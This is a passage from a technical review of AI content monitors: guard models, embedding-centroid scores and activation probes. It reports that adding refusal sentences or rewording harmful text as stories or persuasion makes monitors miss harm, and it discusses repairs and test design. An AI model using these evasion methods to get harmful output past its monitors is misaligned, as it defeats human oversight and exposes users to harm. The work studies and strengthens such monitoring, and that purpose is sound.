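The failure rates may understate the problem because they cover only three refusal sentences. Adding three more raised GuardReasoner-1B's rate from 21.71% to 28.11%. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B, one of the added sentences alone produced a rate of 13.83%, higher than the rate for the original three combined.

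Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In each of three model families, the smaller guard's failure rate, averaged over two test sets and three positions, was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher than the larger one's. Two of the 18 individual comparisons were exceptions. Text encoders are often smaller than any of these guards, but they are trained on different data for a different purpose, so the trend may not apply to them.

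The position of the refusal mattered less than one might expect. These are the average failure rates for the seven guards not trained on Aegis data:

| Test set | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (282 harmful) | 16.39% | 7.66% | 12.17% |
| Aegis 2.0 (394 harmful) | 20.35% | 19.73% | 25.34% |

An operator therefore can't solve the problem by deleting opening apologies before the guard processes the response.

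Five of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the response refuses. Adding a sentence often changed the harm verdict without changing the refusal verdict, so the added sentences don't work only by making the guard treat the response as a refusal. When the harm verdict changed to harmless, the refusal verdict changed from "complies" to "refuses" in 61.6% of cases for WildGuard and 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B. Checking the refusal verdict would therefore miss many of the failures, especially with Qwen3Guard-8B.

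General-purpose language models show a similar bias when they act as judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them to compare the safety of a response with that of the same response with an apology added at the start. The correct answer was that the two were equally safe. Nine judges rated the apologetic copy safer more often than the original, GPT-4 Turbo by a net 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R favored the original by 49 points.

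Those figures can't be compared directly with failure rates, because a slight preference is enough to decide between two nearly identical texts. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily less affected by such additions.

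### Repairing the guards

Feng and colleagues reduced the shortcut by switching off a small part of each guard, without retraining the rest. They collected up to 300 training cases in which an added refusal had changed a correct verdict, plus up to 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses. An optimisation procedure then divided the guard's internal components (attention heads and neurons) into a group that had to preserve its normal verdicts and a group that had to reproduce the mistaken ones. A penalty kept the second group small, and the researchers permanently disabled that group.

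The disabled group made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components. Across the seven guards, the average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The procedure used only refusals at the start, but failures also fell from 7.66% to 2.28% for refusals in the middle and from 12.17% to 2.82% for refusals at the end. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the optimisation, the average failure rate for refusals at the start fell from 17% to 4%.

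Average F1 for detecting harm barely changed on WildGuardTest, from 75.26% to 74.96%, and Feng and colleagues describe ordinary detection as broadly preserved. But average recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, so precision must have fallen. The published figures are enough to recover the number of false alarms. If $T$ is the number of harmful responses caught and $F$ the number of false alarms, then

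$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{T + F + 282} .$$

For Llama Guard 3 8B, $T$ rose from 176 to 218 and $F$ from 37 to 90, out of 1,406 harmless responses. By the same calculation, false alarms increased for all seven guards, and their average false-positive rate rose from 3.7% to 5.8%.

If a guard flags more responses, adding a sentence of any kind may be less likely to push a response's score below the threshold. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from stricter verdicts rather than from removing the shortcut. Lowering the original guard's threshold until it gives as many false alarms as the repaired guard would separate the two effects, but Feng and colleagues don't report this comparison or the control rates after the repair.

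The WildGuard results are the best evidence that the repair does more than make a guard stricter. WildGuard's failure rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%. GuardReasoner-1B improved less, with a failure rate of 11.70% after the repair.

The repair also slightly reduced the average share of genuine refusals recognised, from 98.88% to 96.89% across the five guards that report refusals.

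One failed version of the repair shows why failure rates should be reported with recall. When Feng and colleagues disabled only neurons in WildGuard, the failure rate for refusals at the start dropped to zero, but recall on unaltered responses fell from 67% to 30%, so the guard had fewer correct verdicts to lose when a refusal was added.

### What carries over to embedding scores

The guards' failure rates are not estimates for centroid distance, because the guards were trained on labels and a safe centroid is only an average. But a safe set with many refusals pulls the centroid towards refusal wording, and 82% of the harmless responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are refusals (10,651 of 12,945).

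How far an added refusal moves a harmful response towards such a centroid depends on the refusal's length. Encoders that average over tokens give each passage a weight roughly equal to its share of the text. If a refusal makes up a share $w$ of the tokens, the new embedding is approximately

$$e_{\text{new}} \approx (1-w)\,e_{\text{harmful}} + w\,e_{\text{refusal}} .$$

This is only an approximation, because each token's vector also depends on the text around it.

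In the earlier toy example, the centroid of two refusals was $(0.316, 0.949)$ and the threshold was 0.30. Suppose a harmful response lies at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and an added refusal at $(0.28, 0.96)$. Without the refusal, the response's distance is 0.431 and the monitor flags it. If the refusal makes up a tenth of the text, the distance falls to 0.361 and the monitor still flags the response. If the refusal makes up a fifth, the distance falls to 0.290 and the monitor passes the response. If the centroid instead comes from two ordinary answers, adding a refusal that makes up a fifth of the text raises the distance from 0.001 to 0.011, but the monitor passes the response either way.

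One sentence would usually have less weight than that in a long answer. Ten added words make up 14% of an average BeaverTails answer but 3% of a 300-word answer, and a refusal beyond the encoder's input limit has no weight. Training can give a short phrase far more influence on a guard than its length would suggest, which is one reason to expect a smaller effect on a centroid score than on a guard.

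Adding unsafe examples doesn't remove the problem if none of them contain refusals. Let $r$, $a$ and $u$ be the average embeddings of the refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers in WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts. The difference of means is then

$$\mu_s - \mu_u = 0.82\,(r-u) + 0.18\,(a-u) .$$

The first term compares refusals with harmful answers, so it mixes the difference in harm with the difference between refusing and complying. Only the second term compares answers with other answers. A developer could reduce this mixing by including harmful responses that apologise and by using more harmless answers.

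Encoders can separate refusals from answers. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) plotted the embeddings of GPT-3.5's replies to one selected request from users with different stated backgrounds, and the clusters closely matched refusals and full answers. The plot doesn't show where a harmful answer with an added refusal would lie, because it compares replies that refuse with replies that answer.

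### The missing measurement

Kadadekar's audit comes closest to measuring this directly, but too few of its harmful responses open with refusals for the audit to detect the fault. A score that detected only stock refusals reached an AUC of 0.506 to 0.523 on its datasets, so the audit would barely have detected even complete reliance on refusal wording. On the WildGuardMix responses to harmful prompts, a score that recognised every refusal and ignored harm would reach an AUC of 0.91. Such a score's AUC depends mostly on how many of the harmless responses in the test set are refusals. Mishra and colleagues tested classifiers built on sentence embeddings, but on prompts rather than responses.

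A paired test would settle the question for a particular encoder and safe set. The tester would fix the threshold in advance, then score three versions of each harmful response: the original, one with an added refusal, and one with a neutral addition of the same length. The lengths must match because some encoders' cosine scores depend on length. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) also reports that enough harmless text without a refusal can change guard models' verdicts. In the same paper, WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12% when a model retold the harmful responses as stories.

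The tester should compare how many flagged responses pass after the refusal is added with how many pass after the neutral addition. The tester should also count responses that become flagged, since a score based on distance from a centroid of ordinary answers might flag more harmful responses once they contain a refusal. Recording the change in distance for every response would show a consistent shift even if few responses crossed the threshold.

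Repeating the test with three safe sets, one of ordinary answers, one of refusals and one of both, would show how much of the effect comes from the centroid. The tester should also include responses in which a model declined and then gave harmful content anyway, because these refusals may be longer and more closely tied to the subject than a refusal sentence the tester inserts.

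## Missed harm when the wording changes

Unlike adding a refusal, paraphrasing a harmful response can change nearly every word of it. If the usable content survives, the response is as harmful as before, and a monitor should still flag it. No published study appears to have tested whether monitors that use distance from a safe centroid do so. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on prompts, using probes and text-embedding classifiers, and a smaller one on responses, using guard models.

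### What makes a paraphrase test fair

In a fair paraphrase test, each rewording keeps the usable harmful content, people confirm that it does, and all versions of an item stay in the same data split.

A careless paraphrase can remove the harm from a message. In the surprise-party example, "Keep Saturday free from six, we're celebrating" leaks as much as "The party is on Saturday at six". "The party is coming up soon" leaks no date, so a monitor should pass it. A tester who counted that pass as a miss would make the monitor look worse than it is.

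The people who check whether the rewordings are still harmful should not see the original label or the monitor's score. A language model could do this check more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the monitor. If both miss harm written in a story-like style, the language model will mark those rewordings harmless, which removes from the test the cases that the monitor misses.

A monitor fitted on one version of a response can score another version more easily, so it matters how the data are split. Kadadekar kept all responses to a prompt in the same split for a similar reason. Mishra and colleagues are stricter, keeping each request in the same split as its rewrites and any near-duplicate with a word overlap of at least 0.8.

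The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything never misses a paraphrase. Kadadekar's centroid came close to flagging everything on PKU-SafeRLHF, so rewording would probably reduce its recall very little, and that stability would be useless. The tester should therefore fix the threshold at an acceptable false-positive rate, reword harmless responses in the same ways as harmful ones, and report recall on both the originals and the paraphrases. Several paraphrases of one response aren't independent cases, which affects how many responses the test needs.

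### Probes that respond to form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for harmful prompts respond to harm or to surface patterns. They recorded the activations of seven open chat models (4 to 72 billion parameters) at the last token of each prompt and trained a simple classifier on them to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

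They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a much cruder model that only counts words and short sequences of words. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Because these counts alone separate most of the prompts, high accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. The harmless training prompts in this test came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and each range covers the seven models:

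| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, same datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

On the two harmful datasets, accuracy is the same as recall, so even the best probe missed more than half of each. But these datasets have new topics as well as new wording, and the result doesn't show which caused the misses. Grammar may also have contributed. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss most of AdvBench. But Dolly also contains many questions, and the probes flagged at most 21% of it, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

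To separate form from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in four datasets while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts were harmless, so the correct decision was to pass them. Accuracy was only 8% to 37%, a drop of 63 to 91 percentage points from the originals. (One caption in the paper describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as high, which contradicts both the figures and the text.)

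These errors are false alarms, so they don't measure missed harm. They do show that a probe can give a high score to harmless text with the form of a harmful request. GPT-4o next reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns, and most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and reworded | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and reworded |
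|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% flagged | 17.3% flagged | 75.5% flagged | 9.5% flagged |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged | 79.0% flagged | 2.0% flagged |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% flagged | 0.2% flagged | 63.5% flagged | 0.0% flagged |

Rewording alone changed the verdict on most of these prompts. Wang and colleagues did not reword the harmful originals in the same way, so they did not directly measure how often the probes miss reworded harm. Some reworded harmful prompts would probably get past the probes, but a paraphrase that kept alarming words might still be flagged. The probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions with such words, like "How to kill a Python process".

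In the cleaning step, GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some cleaned prompts must have been odd, and the probes may have flagged them for that reason. Rewording would have removed the oddness too, so the experiment can't fully distinguish a reaction to odd wording from a dependence on sentence patterns.

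Changing the probe didn't solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench, and other types of classifier also failed on the cleaned prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether each prompt was harmful, they classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99% of AdvBench correctly. The models could evidently detect harm that a simple classifier on one activation vector missed.

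In plots of the activations, cleaned prompts lay among the harmful prompts they came from, while unfamiliar datasets formed their own clusters. A score based on distance in such a space would depend heavily on a text's form and the dataset it came from.

### The claim that models encode harm and refusal separately

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a chat model's activations represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether the model will refuse it. If so, a monitor could detect a reworded harmful request even when the new wording leads the model to answer.

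In three chat models, Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token before the reply, which comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. They looked at harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful requests mostly lay closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones, while the refused harmless requests mostly lay closer to the answered harmless ones. Just before the reply, both patterns reversed, so requests grouped by whether the model refused them.

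Zhao and colleagues supported the distinction with an intervention. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by taking a difference of means at each position. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

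Latent Guard turns the first position into a monitor. With $h_l$ the activation at the end of the instruction in layer $l$, and $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ the averages for harmful and harmless training prompts, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{+}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{-}) \right],$$

and it flags the prompt if the score is positive. This is a distance score with two centroids, applied to activations in every layer, and it needs only about 100 prompts of each kind.

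Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had already bypassed the model's refusal. Of the prompts that used persuasion, Latent Guard caught 42%, 65% and 75% on the three models, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 7% and 18%. Further training on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance made the models answer harmful requests but barely changed the score.

The test set contained only attacks that had succeeded, so the model had refused none of them. These figures therefore don't show whether Latent Guard catches more harmful prompts overall. Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 also weren't compared at the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard was already weakest on persuasive prompts, some of which moved the harmfulness score below zero.

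### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on 15 open models from four developers. They built 38 readers, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and one of Zhao's two positions. The main test set contained 2,248 requests from existing datasets, reworded so that their surface suggested the wrong label:

| Type of rewording | Label | Requests |
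|---|---|---|
| Surface changes, such as slang, dialect or misspelling | Harmful | 662 |
| Persuasive framing | Harmful | 750 |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmful | 300 |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmless | 300 |
| Alarming words in an ordinary request | Harmless | 236 |

For comparison, they trained a word-count classifier and two sentence-embedding classifiers on the same examples as the probes, so any difference between the embedding and activation results comes from the representation rather than the training data. The embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders in Kadadekar's audit.

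A model's refusals work as a detector with no adjustable threshold. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful reworded requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones (about 24 of 536). Any monitor can catch more than 32% of the harmful requests by flagging more requests of both kinds. A matched false-alarm comparison prevents this by setting the monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless requests as the model refused, then comparing how many harmful requests each catches.

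The choice of harmless requests used to set the threshold makes a large difference. Mishra and colleagues also tried setting it on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the typical model refused about 1%. A probe then flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the model had answered, and 79% of the jailbreak-style ones. At the same threshold, it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests. The probe was therefore partly detecting unusual wording, which makes the high detection rates weaker evidence that harm remains detectable after rewording.

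With false alarms matched on the reworded requests, the medians over the 15 models were:

| Detector | Input or position | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | Reply | | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | End of instruction | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | End of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | End of instruction | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
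| Embedding, linear classifier | Text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Embedding, neural network | Text | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, 100 examples per class | Just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |

The monitors had 2,000 training examples per class, except for Llama Guard 3, which needed no further training, and the Latent Guard in the last row, which had 100. Every monitor had an AUC of at least 0.96 on held-out prompts from the training sources, so a test without rewording would have shown almost none of these differences.

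The two embedding classifiers in the table give the nearest published estimate of how a text-embedding score performs on reworded harm. Their AUC fell from about 0.98 or 0.99 on familiar prompts to about 0.80, and they missed roughly two-thirds of the harmful requests. They had learned from 2,000 harmful examples, and a safe centroid uses none, so it would probably do worse, although nobody has checked. These classifiers were also tested on requests, which give an encoder less text than responses do.

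The median model refused 65% of the harmful requests with surface changes but only 5% of those with persuasive framing. Persuasion also lowered the rankings of Latent Guard and the embedding classifiers. A linear probe at the end of the instruction avoided that loss when it had 2,000 examples per class. Its AUC on persuasive requests was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and the advantage held in all 15 models, possibly because a sentence encoder averages the request with the respectable argument around it.

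Llama Guard 3's results show why a paraphrase test should count how many harmful requests the guard still flags after rewording. No type of rewording lowered its AUC by more than 0.03. But when requests it had flagged in plain wording were rewritten persuasively, it flagged only 11% of them. AUC changed little because reworded harmful requests still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, but many scored below the guard's fixed threshold.

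### A judgment of harm or a plan to refuse

In the table, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful requests across models when applied just before the reply, compared with 32% for the model's refusal. The median improvement within a model was smaller, at 7.4 points. The improvement was statistically clear in 12 of the 15 models, and no model got clearly worse. When applied at the end of the instruction, Latent Guard did clearly worse than the refusal in 13 models, even with the same training examples.

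Mishra and colleagues attribute the gain to better detection of the model's decision to refuse. They treat a score as a mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's tendency to refuse it, which they call a plan. Accuracy can't separate the two because models mostly refuse harmful requests, so the researchers used requests on which two models disagreed.

Take models A and B, and keep only requests that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which A's monitor ranks A's refusals above A's answers, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The test statistic is

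$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1 .$$

Suppose both monitors give identical scores, as they would if each only judged the text. Suppose also that A refuses requests scored 0.9 and 0.6 and answers those scored 0.7 and 0.2, while B does the reverse. A's refusals outrank its answers in three of four pairs, so $\pi_{AB} = 0.75$. B's do so in one of four, so $\pi_{BA} = 0.25$ and $\Pi = 0$. If each monitor instead tracked its own model's refusals perfectly, both AUCs and $\Pi$ would be 1. A real refusal score, the probability that a reply begins with a typical refusal opening, gave only 0.49 on the reworded requests.

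Latent Guard's value there was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. On a separate set of 1,048 requests, the values were 0.04 and 0.23. This supports Zhao's claim that the two positions carry different information, and extends it from three models to 15. But a value near zero doesn't prove that a score measures harm, because a tendency to refuse that all the models share would also cancel out.

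Several other results link the gain to the refusal decision. Readers deliberately built as refusal directions caught 40% to 45% of harmful requests, about the same as Latent Guard. A linear probe at this position got worse when given more examples labelled for harm. With 100 examples per class it caught 8.2 points more than the refusal, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. None of the 38 readers had a $\Pi$ between 0.18 and 0.25. Those with $\Pi$ up to 0.18 had median gains of at most 3 points, while those at 0.25 or above gained 4 to 10.

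Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for stock phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer, and a monitor that flagged the request appeared to catch harm that the model had not refused. In a review of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful requests, a language model classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or unrecognised refusals.

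That review sampled from counted answers in general, not specifically those Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies to flagged requests, and three or four complied outright. The monitor therefore catches some genuine failures, but the share is still uncertain. Mishra and colleagues name the next test as judging every reply in full, which would settle the share.

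A monitor that follows the model's refusal decision tends to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Out of 750 persuasive harmful requests, each of three models examined more closely answered between 366 and 568 that Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard also failed to flag. Such a monitor is useful for predicting a refusal early, but it is a poor independent check.

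The newer study confirms that the positions differ, but it does not show that the judgment at the end of the instruction is robust. Latent Guard did worse there than word counts from the larger training set in every model, and the stronger probes only matched sentence embeddings overall. Llama Guard 3 also beat Latent Guard in every model, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found Latent Guard comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better.

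The one exception came when the threshold was matched only on harmless requests with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then caught about 50 percentage points more than the refusal, while the embedding classifiers gained little. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping, so it had mostly replaced one kind of false alarm with another.

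As a test of paraphrased harm, the experiment splits its data well but does less to confirm that the reworded requests are still harmful. Each label comes from the source dataset, and nobody checked every harmful rewording. If a persuasive version asks for something milder than the original, passing it may be correct. The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold is also uncertain. With 24 false alarms among 536 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 6.6%.

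### Reworded responses

Eiras and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on responses. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with them in at least 99% of cases. The miss rates of four guard models were:

| Guard | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
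|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage point represents half a response, so the smaller changes are uncertain. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more stories than originals, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could be due to chance, since a two-sided sign test gives a probability of 6% even if all the changes went in the same direction.

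The stories also made three of the guards flag fewer harmless responses. For example, the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. Some of the extra misses could therefore reflect lower scores for all stories, and a threshold set on harmless stories would recover part of the loss. It probably wouldn't recover all of it for the HarmBench classifier, whose accuracy fell from 83% to 75%.

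The rewriting instructions required the model to keep the original keywords, so this is a fairly mild test. A paraphrase that also replaced the keywords could cause more misses, particularly in a monitor that depends on vocabulary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language-model judges, cites Eiras and colleagues among works that found substantially more misses after minor style changes.

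None of this measures safe-centroid distance. Kadadekar reports no paraphrase test and explicitly leaves robustness to attack outside the audit. Geometry gives a limit on how far a paraphrase could move the score, though not an estimate. If $\theta(u,v)$ is the angle between two embeddings, then for a response $z$, its paraphrase $z'$ and the centroid $c$,

$$\theta(z', c) \geq \theta(z, c) - \theta(z, z') .$$

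A response and its paraphrase can have a cosine of 0.95 and still be about 18° apart. With the toy threshold of 0.30, the monitor flags responses at least 45.6° from the centroid. In the worst case, a paraphrase could bring a response from as far as 63.8° to the threshold, so any response with a distance between 0.30 and about 0.56 could escape.

The direction in which a paraphrase moves a response depends on its style. If the safe set consists mostly of friendly explanations, rewriting harmful answers as friendly explanations could move all of them towards the centroid. A move of this size in a random direction would rarely let a response escape detection. In 384 dimensions, it would on average take the response slightly farther from the centroid, by about 0.035 from a starting distance of 0.30 and 0.022 from 0.56, with random variation of only about 0.01 either way. An operator could check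 whether style moves responses towards the centroid by rewriting a few dozen harmful responses in the style of the safe set and measuring the average change in distance, before collecting enough paraphrases to estimate a miss rate.

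## Distance scores that use more than one average

Kadadekar's negative result doesn't apply to distance scores that also use the spread of the safe examples or the position of harmful ones. Three recent designs use such scores, and together they make the strongest case for monitoring by distance. Two mainly score prompts and the third scores whole conversations, so their results apply only indirectly to monitoring responses.

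### Distance relative to the usual spread

Mahalanobis distance divides a departure from the average by the amount that the examples normally vary in that direction:

$$d_M(h, \mu, \Sigma) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)} .$$

Here $h$ is the new text's vector, $\mu$ is the average, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In one dimension, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average.

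It can disagree with cosine distance. Suppose safe texts have an average of $(1, 1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and no correlation between the two:

| New text | Cosine distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | 0.051 | $1/0.5 = 2$ |
| $(1, 1.4)$ | 0.014 | $0.4/0.1 = 4$ |

The text at $(2, 1)$ is riskier by cosine distance, but the text at $(1, 1.4)$ is riskier by Mahalanobis distance. Safe texts often differ in the first coordinate, perhaps because it mostly reflects their topic, so a departure of 1 is fairly ordinary. They hardly differ in the second, so a departure of 0.4 is unusual.

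The correction can make a large difference on real embeddings. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the safe average had an AUC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. But Mahalanobis distance still measures only how unusual a text is relative to the safe examples.

### Safe and harmful prototypes

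In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz and colleagues use harmful examples as well. Their detector scores a prompt from the chat model's hidden states at the prompt's last token, which the model computes anyway before it replies. At each layer they compute one average, or prototype, for safe prompts and another for harmful prompts, with a single covariance matrix for both. They turn the two Mahalanobis distances into a probability of harm, then combine the layers with learned weights, many of which are zero. (As printed, their formula gives the higher probability to the class that is farther away, presumably because a minus sign is missing.)

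Because both classes share $\Sigma$, comparing the squared distances gives a simple result:

$$d_M^2(h, \mu_s) - d_M^2(h, \mu_u) = 2\,h^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_u - \mu_s) + \text{constant} .$$

This is the difference of means again, with each direction divided by its variance. In the toy case, let the harmful average be $(1.5, 1.2)$. The plain difference is $(0.5, 0.2)$, which depends mostly on the first coordinate. Dividing by the variances, 0.25 and 0.01, gives $(2, 20)$, which depends almost entirely on the second. So at each layer the detector draws a flat boundary between the classes, as a linear probe does, but calculates it from averages and variances.

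Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted the detector on WildGuardMix prompts and tested it on eight prompt datasets. The average F1 scores were:

| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Straight-line | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

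With one layer, changing the distance raised F1 by 6 to 10 points, and adding layers after that raised it by at most another 3.4 points. The guard models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.9 and 79.6, so only the OLMo2 version beat the better guard model. All four versions did much worse on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages. Their F1 scores there were 64 to 77.

The detector gave competitive results with about 1,000 labelled prompts, and scoring a prompt adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested it as a filter that replaces the reply to any flagged prompt with a stock refusal. For Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply fell from 78% to 16%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. The replies were classified with WildGuard, which often misses harmful responses that contain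 refusal language, so the true share of harmful replies may be higher.

### A model of typical safe use

Ganguly and colleagues presented a guardrail called T3 at ICLR 2026. It models typical safe use, without using any harmful examples, and flags whatever departs from it. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts from three public instruction datasets and embedded them with three text encoders.

Let $X$ be the $m$ safe texts and $Y$ the batch of $n$ texts under test. Around each safe text $x_i$, draw a ball $B(x_i)$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $X$. Around the new text $y$, draw a ball $B(y)$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in $Y$. Each encoder then gives four statistics, two of which have names that usually mean something else:

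| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\mathbb{1}[\,y \in \bigcup_i B(x_i)\,]$ | Whether $y$ is inside any safe text's ball |
| Density | $\frac{1}{km}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,y \in B(x_i)\,]$ | How many safe texts' balls contain $y$, rescaled |
| Recall | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,x_i \in B(y)\,]$ | Share of safe texts inside $y$'s ball |
| Coverage | $\mathbb{1}[\,\exists i: x_i \in B(y)\,]$ | Whether $y$'s ball contains any safe text |

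The three encoders produce 12 numbers per text. Ganguly and colleagues model the numbers for safe texts with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe examples. With the mixture, the risk score is $-\log p(T(y))$, where $T(y)$ is the list of 12 numbers for text $y$ and $p$ is the fitted density.

By these formulas, recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the batch. In an example with $k = 1$, four safe texts are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the prompt being tested is at 6. If the only other prompt in the batch is at 6.5, the ball around 6 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no safe text, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the other prompt is at 2.5, the radius is 3.5 and the ball contains the safe texts at 3 and 4, so recall is 0.5 and coverage is 1. In the conference poster for *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly,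 Singh and colleagues describe these last two values as signs of typical text.

A harmful prompt could therefore look more suspicious in a benchmark full of similar prompts than among ordinary traffic. Batch size also affects the score. For safe text, the expected recall is $k/n$, which for $k = 5$ is 0.16 in a batch of 32 and 0.005 in a batch of 1,000. An operator would need to score each new text alongside the same set of other texts, or the meaning of the threshold would change with the traffic.

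The results vary widely between test sets. The table shows the SVM version of T3 next to one of the baselines, a Gaussian model fitted directly to one encoder's embeddings of safe prompts:

| Harmful test set | T3, AUC | T3, safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harm | Gaussian baseline, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.728 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.625 |
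| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.274 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.416 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.230 |

The baseline's AUC is below 0.5 on four of the six sets, which means it ranks safe text as riskier than harmful text more often than not. Kadadekar's proof concerned a single average, but this baseline has the same problem even though it also models the spread of safe text. T3's neighbour statistics kept the AUC above 0.5 on all six sets, though only narrowly on the last two.

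Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold reduction from the best baseline, a guard model at 75.2%. But their results include a better baseline, the commercial Perspective API, at 51.7%. Perspective did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments.

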